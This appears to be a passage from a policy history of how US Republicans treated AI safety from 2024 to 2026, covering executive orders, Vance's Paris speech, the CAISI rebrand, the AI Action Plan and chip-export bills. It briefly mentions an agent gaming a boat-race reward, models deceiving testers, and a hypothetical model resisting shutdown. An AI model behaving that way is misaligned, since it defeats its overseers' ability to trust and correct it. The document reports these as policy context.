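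The repeal's main legal effect was to end the reporting requirement for developers. Agencies had already carried out much of the rest of Biden's order, including writing the reports he asked for. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". Some of that work had become regulation, such as a rule against discrimination when health programs use AI. A president cannot cancel a final rule just by revoking the order that led to it. The agency has to conduct a new rulemaking, as Divyansh Kaushik of the firm American Policy Ventures had pointed out when Republicans adopted the platform. The AI Safety Institute also stayed open for the time being.

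Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan and were also to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything the review found in conflict with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

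Trump wrote that this second order "revokes certain existing AI policies", but he did not name any that it revoked immediately. It mostly gave instructions to officials and placed no new duties on AI companies. He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", repeating the platform's complaint about left-wing ideas. The word "safe" appears in the order only where it cites the title of Biden's order. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, quoted Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a strategy.

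### Rival explanations for the party label

Some Republicans supported AI safety measures in the fourteen months between the Iowa rally and the repeal. Tech Policy Press reported that the Republican-led House Science Committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024. One of them, which passed by voice vote, would have had NIST catalog industry practices on safety and security. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed federal oversight of extreme AI risks that year. A House task force on AI had twelve members from each party. After the election, the Washington Examiner observed in *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration* that neither party had become "synonymous with either regulating or supporting the technology".

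Trump's circle was divided. It included Andreessen but also Elon Musk, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by a former Democratic congressman, gathered signatures to have Musk appointed Trump's AI adviser. One of its officers told The Washington Times (2024) that Musk had "consistently sounded the alarm about AI's potential risks".

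Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that issuing such a large order without Congress "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". The institute reproduces his statement in *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*. The best evidence for his view is that Rounds, a Republican, wanted an AI law and disliked the order because it was not one. The attorneys general also accepted the order's goal but criticized how Biden pursued it.

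But Thierer was not a neutral judge, since he had testified against the order and favored light regulation. "Derailed" is also too strong, because both parties kept working together on AI bills through 2024. It is unclear how much momentum there was to lose. Connolly told the March hearing that none of the 28 AI bills had become law, and that Congress had enacted only 31 laws of any kind, half of them to name post offices. The use of executive power also cannot explain Trump's complaint about censorship or Cruz's attack on a bill.

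Another explanation is that Republicans would have opposed anything Biden did on AI. This fits the way Trump revoked the order, along with other orders and without discussing it. It also helps explain why the platform ignored how much the two presidents' AI policies had in common. Trump had signed his own orders on AI in his first term, including one on "trustworthy" AI in government, and Givens pointed out that Biden had built on them.

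Republicans were more selective than this explanation would predict. Mace liked the hiring provisions. A week before leaving office, Biden signed an order to make federal land available for AI data centers, and Trump told reporters that it "sounds to me like it's something that I would like". *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) treated his support for the order as a notable exception. His remark is weak evidence on its own, because he did not seem familiar with the order and revoked it the following July (notes to the U.S. Code, CounselStack). Still, he initially judged the order by whether he wanted data centers, even though it was Biden's.

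AI safety advocates have argued about their own share of the blame. Some think they made a mistake by taking their proposals to whoever held power, which in 2023 meant the Biden administration. An executive order has no co-sponsors, so no Republican had a reason to defend it. These critics also argue that the order did little to reduce catastrophic risk by itself. Stronger rules would have required legislation, which going around Congress made harder to pass. The critics would have insisted on a Republican co-sponsor for every proposal, even if it meant waiting until a crisis made legislators ready to act.

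Other advocates answer that nobody expected Congress to act soon, and that waiting is a poor plan for people who think time is short. They argue that the order made testing a normal subject of policy, and that a company that must report an alarming result has a reason to fix the problem first. They also dispute how lasting the damage was. Some who talked with Republican staff in 2025 found them open to the subject and waiting for the new administration's position, which suggests that the staff were following a weak party cue rather than a settled conviction.

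Republican co-sponsors would probably have helped, but less than the critics hope. The Future of AI Innovation Act had several, along with support from large AI companies, but Cruz still attacked it and the full Senate never voted on it. Its Republican sponsors did, however, have a stake in the AI Safety Institute that none of them had in the reporting requirement. Advocates could also have worked harder for Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2023 licensing framework, though its stricter controls might have put off other Republicans.

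## The Paris speech and what the new administration dropped and kept, 2025

Republican staff waiting for the new administration's position on AI got a first account of it on 11 February 2025, when Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit with Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The series had begun at Bletchley Park in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and Vance used the old name to draw a contrast. He said in his first minute that he was not there "to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

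### Four commitments and a concession

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes and made four commitments:

- to keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the partner other countries choose;
- to avoid excessive regulation, which he said "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off";
- to keep American AI free of ideological bias and out of the hands of censors;
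- to make AI a source of jobs and higher productivity for American workers.

A government could keep all four promises and still test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Only the promise about regulation put such tests at risk, and the regulations Vance criticized were two European Union laws on other subjects, the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

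Vance promised workers "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions, the same phrase Biden had used in his order, though Biden's promise also included collective bargaining.

Vance was most dismissive of safety when discussing energy. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. Countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. But he also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to improve their military intelligence and surveillance. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". For much the same reason, Biden had required developers to report how they secured their model weights. Vance also supported protecting children from online predators, which he distinguished from stopping adults from reading what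 a government considers misinformation.

Near the end of the speech, Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which is dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. About half a minute before finishing, he added that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". He was arguing that governments worried too much about safety, not that AI is harmless. His party's supporters probably took a simpler message from the speech, because the opening contrast and the line about hand-wringing are much easier to remember and repeat than a late qualification.

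Fortune (2025) reported that the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for responsible AI development. Britain did not sign either. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and AI-driven disinformation. Britain had a center-left Labour government, so dropping the word "safety" and some of the social concerns that went with it was not in itself a sign of Republican politics.

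### Why a large company might want safety rules

Vance also questioned the motives of people who ask for safety rules. He said that those who demand regulation most aggressively very often "already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" requests a safety rule, he argued, officials should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. He had made a similar argument as a senator the previous July.

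This is an argument about regulatory capture, in which a law or regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Fixed costs are one way this can happen. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $5 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $10 million, and investors might decide not to fund the start-up. The large company would then have fewer competitors, and it could gain more from that than it spent on complying with the rule.

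Large companies can also influence what the rules say. A government that wants to regulate frontier models needs technical advice, and many of the people who can give it work for the companies that build the models. They may recommend the tests their employers already run. No one has to lie for this to happen, since an executive can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from rules that keep others out of the market.

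Vance's suspicion had some basis, since Altman had supported a national AI regulator in 2023, when OpenAI already led the market. But how much a rule helps incumbents depends on its design. The licensing plan that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that year would have fit Vance's description better than Biden's reporting requirement, because a company without a license could not have entered the market. Biden's general threshold of 10^26 operations applied only to training runs that very few companies could afford.

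Self-interest is also weak evidence about whether the danger is real. A large drug company may benefit from required clinical trials that smaller competitors struggle to pay for, and the trials may still keep harmful drugs off the market. Vance's question is worth asking about a particular rule, but the answer can be that both the public and the incumbent gain.

### Sacks and Anthropic

Eight months later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the accusation against Anthropic. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

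Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had just published a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people in 2025 to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. He also recalled an experiment he and Amodei had described at OpenAI in 2016. They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the same targets for points, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race.

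Sacks could find some support in the speech. Clark said he was "deeply afraid" and that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". But his requests were modest. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labor groups and religious leaders, and he told the public to force companies to share data on jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems (those whose goals differ from what people intend). Such requirements would usually cost less to meet than a licensing requirement, and they would also apply to Clark's own employer.

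Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive published a longer answer, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei listed the company's work for the government, including a $200 million defense agreement, and said it had hired people from both parties. He said he preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also quoted a recent remark by Vance, much friendlier than anything Vance had said about safety in Paris, that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the country should maximize the good.

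The charge about start-ups rested largely on SB 53, a California law. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to support it. Amodei said the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. By his account, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, had asked for rules that would apply to itself but not to small competitors. Such rules seem unlikely to do start-ups much direct harm.

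Sacks's charge would be stronger if it were about other large developers. Anthropic already published reports on its models' behavior, including the one Clark cited, so it would have to change fairly little under a law that required companies to publish their safety procedures. A competitor that disclosed less would have to change more. That could give Anthropic a commercial advantage, although competitors could remove it by adopting the same practices.

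Other people in the dispute also had financial interests, and dismissing every argument about AI regulation from someone with a financial stake would leave few to consider. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, ran the competing developer xAI.

The exchange quickly turned partisan. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the AI safety lobby and effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on catastrophic risk, had traditionally allied themselves with the left and were angry about losing influence. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to make laws for the whole country. Krishnan gave Republicans a much more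 explicit party cue than Vance had in his speech, because he told them which side the safety advocates were on.

Some of the hostility had little to do with safety. Nolan noted that Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Sacks said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as the administration's enemy. Sacks denied singling out the company and said the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 in a dispute over the limits it set on military use of its models.

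That July, critics again accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own benefit. Amodei denied ever trying to protect his company's closed models by calling for a ban on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some of the industry's largest incumbents were therefore asking for less regulation, the opposite of what Vance had said to expect.

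### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In February 2025, Fortune discussed the possibility that job cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute, while noting that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing. On 3 June, Lutnick announced that he was turning the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This overstated the old institute's power, since its guidance was voluntary and the reporting requirement had ended when Trump revoked Biden's order.

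The two mandates differ in purpose and scope. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) says the institute's work under Biden covered "the spectrum of risks". Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) lists advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good safety practices among the institute's goals.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 strategy | CAISI, 2025 mandate |
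|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and securing commercial AI |
| Risks covered | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Work abroad | Develop rules with countries that uphold human rights, safety and trust | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
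| Foreign AI systems | Not a central goal | Assess adversaries' systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |

The list of risks no longer included threats to individual rights. The argument for testing changed along with the name. In 2024 the Commerce Department had said that beneficial AI depends on AI safety. Lutnick instead justified testing as a way to understand what new systems could do and to keep them secure. Loss of control is hard to place under a mandate for "demonstrable risks", since most of the early signs of it have come from laboratory tests.

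But CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had wanted Musk as Trump's AI adviser, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties.

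Paulo Carvao disagreed in an opinion article the following month, arguing that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and global competitiveness (Carvao, 2025). He was right that the institute's priorities had changed, since they no longer included individual rights and now included a new role abroad. Americans for Responsible Innovation was right about the work most relevant to catastrophic risk, the testing of models for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

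CAISI's design also creates a risk of industry capture, which Lutnick did not discuss. It was supposed to test companies' models under voluntary agreements while serving as the industry's main contact in government. A developer that disliked its findings could refuse to cooperate next time. Vance had warned about companies using safety rules against competitors, but a tester that relies on companies' cooperation could also benefit incumbents.

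### What the AI Action Plan removed

On 23 July 2025, Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan he had ordered in January. In the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" fairly summarizes the Republican case in 2024, which was mostly about what might follow the order.

The administration told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's separate guidance on generative AI does mention it, and Cruz had complained about that guidance the year before, so the administration may have meant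 both documents.

Removing words from a voluntary guide matters more as a rejection of Biden's view that civil rights were part of AI safety than for its practical effect. It would not repeal any law against discrimination, and a company could still check whether its hiring software treated applicants fairly, though the government would be less likely to suggest it.

The administration remained interested in chatbots' output. It wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and it wanted CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also planned to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, to see whether they unduly burdened AI innovation, and to limit federal AI funding for states whose AI rules it considered burdensome.

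### Which risks stayed in the plan

The administration also wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It listed cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Biden had used the same dangers, except explosives, to decide which models developers had to report.

CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with the companies, and agencies were to recruit leading researchers to help. The rationale was partly about intelligence, since American models were ahead and their capabilities probably indicated what foreign adversaries would be able to do later. A Republican who dismissed talk of AI catastrophe could support the tests on that basis.

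Trump's advisers kept Biden's plan to make federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened both orders and customers, but called for enforcing the requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They also wanted suppliers to share data, so that a customer whom one company had turned away for suspicious behavior could not simply go to another.

Biden's definition had included models that could evade human control through deception. The 2025 plan did not list this among the national security risks that CAISI should test for, but it did recommend research on a closely related problem. It admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this made their behavior hard to predict. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental military technology, was to start a program with CAISI and the National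 Science Foundation on three subjects:

- interpretability, which means explaining how a model arrives at its answers;
- control, which means keeping a system within limits people have set, even when it does not behave as intended;
- adversarial robustness, which means resisting inputs that someone has designed to make a system fail.

Researchers who worry about loss of control had long wanted work like this. The administration justified it differently, saying that the military could not rely on unpredictable systems when lives were at stake. The same research could serve both purposes. An interpretability method that shows why a targeting system misidentified a truck may also help researchers find out whether a model is deceiving its developers. But a program built around military reliability might neglect problems that appear only in more capable systems.

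The administration also recommended planning for AI failures that could disrupt critical services. It left some room for later regulation by saying that regulators should eventually explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

### How much of the substance survived

Safety advocates liked much of the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that many of its provisions reflected an emerging consensus between the parties, but warned that the sections on state funding and "objective" models could deepen divisions. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, recognized "forward-looking proposals" in the research agenda. Three months before its fight with Sacks, Anthropic welcomed the plan's emphasis on safety testing but said the country still needed transparency standards and strict export controls.

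On catastrophic risk, the largest difference between the two administrations' policies was whether developers had to report dangerous test results to the government. Suppose a developer discovered during its own tests that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Biden's order required the company to tell the government if the model met the reporting threshold. Under the 2025 policies, CAISI might find the problem if the company agreed to testing, but nothing in the plan required the company to report it. Under either administration's policies, the company could still release the model.

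The administration deliberately ended compulsory reporting and abandoned most of the civil rights agenda. It kept the government's interest in weapons and cyberattacks, and it endorsed the kind of research on controlling AI that many safety advocates wanted. Krishnan, who accused those advocates of belonging to the left, helped write the plan. He seems to have objected more to their politics and their laws than to the technical work they wanted done.

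Officials continued to avoid the word "safety" after 2025. NIST's consortium of companies and researchers working on AI measurement dropped it from its name in 2026, a change FedScoop traced to the Action Plan. Yet NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, and another consortium group was to study bias in generative AI.

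## Recasting safety as national security and competitiveness, late 2024 to 2026

Some safety advocates had begun changing their vocabulary before Trump took office. The company AE Studio works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2024 its staff spent months talking to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won. That November, *Making a conservative case for alignment* (AE Studio, 2024) described their pitch to readers of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. Few of those readers were likely to have tried it themselves, since fewer than 2 percent of the alignment researchers and effective altruists the company had surveyed earlier that year identified as conservative.

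AE Studio argued that preventing AI from disempowering people is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves a society's existing values and institutions. It also told Republicans that alignment did not require slower progress. That claim depends on the size of the alignment tax, researchers' term for the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. AE Studio hoped for techniques with a negative tax, which would make a system both safer and more capable, and expected the new government to reject any with a large positive tax. If the safest way to train a model made it noticeably worse at writing software, for example, the argument from American technological leadership would count against using that method.

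AE Studio reported that Republican staff and members of the House AI task force were receptive in its meetings with them, especially when they heard about weak security at AI labs and Chinese theft of intellectual property. Some suggested more money for the AI Safety Institute, and lawmakers liked the idea of a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This is the company's own account, and it acknowledged that it does the kind of research it was recommending.

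Advocates could make their case formally in early 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, one aim of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks among those who replied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent 26 recommendations, grouped under the three goals Trump had named in his January order: national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

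### New reasons for familiar requests

The group asked Trump to keep the AI Safety Institute, which it described largely as a source of intelligence. It expected frontier models to be able to design deadly pathogens or devastating cyberattacks within a few years. It argued that the government could prepare only if it knew what the models could do, and that the institute had the staff to find out. Under the group's proposal, the institute would report its findings to the National Security Council. It would also test foreign models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, to measure how far ahead the United States was. CAISI's mandate later included both kinds of testing.

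The argument for protecting model weights changed more. Biden had made developers report how they secured their weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead stressed that weights cost billions of dollars to develop and might have decisive military uses, and that the labs' defenses were "woefully inadequate" against foreign governments. It wanted the National Security Agency and the FBI to help the labs, partly by staging realistic break-ins to find weaknesses. Labs could decline, but the government would then deny them defense contracts and the use of federal land for their data centers. The new argument sacrifices little of the original safety goal, because the same security measures help prevent theft whether the concern is Chinese competition or the use of a stolen model without safeguards.

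The competitive case for export controls on chips was that developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, so a country that cannot buy or make enough of them will fall behind. Because hackers and scammers can rent chips from cloud companies, the group also wanted to make other countries' access to American chips depend on whether their cloud companies checked who their customers were. A lead over China could also give American developers time for safety work, if they chose to use it that way.

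Alignment was the hardest request to recast in terms of national security and competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it reliability, arguing that businesses would not fully adopt AI until it stopped making major errors and that China might solve the problem first. AE Studio went further, writing that an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "would threaten American sovereignty just as much as a Chinese-built one."

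Reliability and alignment overlap, but they are different goals. A bank wants a model that doesn't misread loan applications. An alignment researcher also worries about a model that reads every application correctly but deceives the people testing it. Reliability research may help with alignment, but a government that funds only what businesses ask for could easily overlook alignment.

### From a license to a contract condition

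Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 licensing plan is a useful comparison because it and the 2025 submission both dealt with dangerous models.

| | Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Developers of state-of-the-art models that hold government contracts |
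| What they would have to do | Test models before deployment, manage their risks and govern their data | Demonstrate robust safeguards against biological and other weapons of mass destruction |
| Reporting of incidents | Compulsory | Voluntary and confidential |
| Penalty for refusing | No license | No government contract |

Suppose a developer that sells only to consumers finds that its new model resists attempts to shut it down. Under the 2023 plan, the company would have needed a license, and a regulator could have audited how it managed the risk. The 2025 contract condition would not apply to a company without a government contract, and it covers weapons, not resistance to shutdown. The company could choose whether to report the problem through the voluntary channel.

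The later version had a practical advantage, since a president can change contract terms without Congress and many leading developers want government business. But it left out the rule covering all developers and most of the protection against loss of control. The comparison shows how much less an advocate thought worth requesting from a Republican administration, though not that the group had changed its mind, since it had not written the 2023 plan.

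### Loss of control without an enemy

Security arguments usually start with an enemy, such as a spy or a terrorist, but loss of control may not involve one. A company's model may fail even if everyone there wants it to work as intended. The 2025 submission mentions keeping powerful systems "under human control" only in its introduction, and it says the most plausible catastrophic risks of the next four years are in biology and cybersecurity.

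That may have been a sincere judgment about timing rather than a concession to Republicans. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still thought models were not capable enough to enable loss of control. Some of the group's other proposals would also help with loss of control, including the incident channel, which covers "dangerous or harmful behavior by AI", and legal protection for employees who report dangerous activity, even if it is lawful. AE Studio goes further by comparing an unaligned system to a Chinese one, which treats the system itself as the foreign threat. That comparison gives officials who accept it a security reason to care about loss of control, but those who worry only about China can support nearly everything in the submission without accepting it.

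### Racing and slowing down

The rivalry with China is also the main Republican argument against slowing AI development. If the greatest danger is that China gets ahead, a rule that delays an American developer is itself dangerous. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), submitted on the same day as the comment from Americans for Responsible Innovation, called "permissionless" AI development key to the country's economy and security. Both groups could appeal to the same official's fear of China, even though Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted models tested and Alliance for the Future wanted fewer rules.

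Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted safety testing and faster permits for data centers, power lines and chip factories. It did not ask for a slowdown, and none of its 26 recommendations resembled the 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful models.

Some readers of AE Studio's post objected to racing at all. One compared it to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, each sure he can turn in time. The longer they wait for each other to give way, the less room for error they have, and good steering doesn't help a driver who turns too late. The commenter also said that China had shown no interest in a race.

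A more sympathetic reader replied that being tough on China does not rule out agreements with it. Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and a Republican president could do something similar on AI if the deal served American interests and each side could verify that the other was complying. AE Studio answered that the United States should lead in both capabilities and safety.

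Whether those goals conflict depends on the size of the lead and how much safety work delays development. A developer with a two-year lead can spend three months on testing and stay well ahead, but the same delay would use up a three-month lead. In that case, the argument that persuaded a Republican to support testing becomes a reason to skip it. Advocates who argue from competition therefore need either safety methods that cause little delay or a large lead, and they can't be sure of having either when a dangerous model appears.

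The new vocabulary can also look insincere. AE Studio warned against "feigning allegiance" and said lawmakers needed to hear from genuine conservatives, not pretenders. Biden's order already covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, so advocates had not invented the security concerns for Trump's benefit. But a Republican who agrees to testing because of China may feel misled on learning later that some of its supporters also want a pause in AI development. Opponents of the chip measures in Congress tried to use that suspicion.

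### Chip controls lose in 2025

When the Biden administration began restricting chip sales to China in 2022, export controls were not yet an AI safety cause, and many supporters cared mainly about China's military. In its last week, in January 2025, the administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips various countries could buy. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called the rule misguided and credited Trump's first term with laying the foundation for American success in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to keep and strengthen the rule. His administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it.

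Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, then proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. He tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Members often attach measures that might fail alone to this bill because Congress has passed it every year for decades. Banks defended his proposal on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First amendment", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a press article reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

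Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported Banks with an argument about supply and competition rather than catastrophe. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, he called advanced chips the "jet engine" of American AI and argued that every chip sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use.

Nvidia still brought fears of AI catastrophe into the debate. In Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), a company spokesperson said the Diffusion Rule had been based on "doomer science fiction" and accused supporters of the new bill of trying to overturn Trump's AI plan. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia was giving Republicans a reason to distrust the bill regardless of its stated purpose, even though a Republican had written it.

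*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also raised a serious policy objection, arguing that the bill had drifted from security into protectionism. The bill would ration chips that companies could already legally sell to China, in order to fix a shortage that Nvidia said did not exist. The criticism fits Carson's statement fairly well, since he had asked Congress to favor American customers as well as keep chips from an adversary.

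TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump to argue against the bill and that lawmakers soon dropped it from the defense package. In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lawfare, officials argued that it was better for American companies to earn revenue and the Treasury to collect a 25 percent tariff than to leave the market to Chinese chipmakers.

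### The three bills of 2026

Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that same month. He wanted Congress to oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025).

Sacks opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, also opposed it, writing that Congress would take power from the president and that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could end up deciding China policy. She added that the bill's supporters in the media were largely "Never-Trumpers, ex-Biden staffers" and Democratic AI executives such as Amodei, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing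 pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. Despite this clear party cue, the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with at most two Republicans voting against it.

Two other bills joined it over the following months. By early December, when Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, described the versions that congressional negotiators had accepted, the three measures would do the following:

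- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies itself after a period of negotiation.

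The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In the Senate, the bill's managers put all three chip measures into a package of amendments that month. This version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website. Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of the Iran war and the cost, not the chip controls.

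In November the measures were still in the Senate's version. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that Jeffries had promised to work to get them into the final text. His promise suggests that the House bill did not contain them, but they had support in the House. Its Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three, and Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, also supported adding chip restrictions.

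### A scandal and a change in the White House

The bills benefited that month when Democrats won both chambers and Huang admitted to an affair with a business partner whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company, Megaspeed, was already under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed it to. Mast also released records showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms, though none of those chips had shipped by then.

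Trump had not endorsed the bills, but Mast said the White House had added the provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three measures in the final defense package. Eastland noted that officials usually lobby for final changes at this stage, as they had when the GAIN AI Act was removed a year earlier.

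The length of the chip ban was less clear. Lau and colleagues described a revised November draft as a permanent ban, while Eastland reported a minimum of 18 months after Scott's approval. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act to let equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

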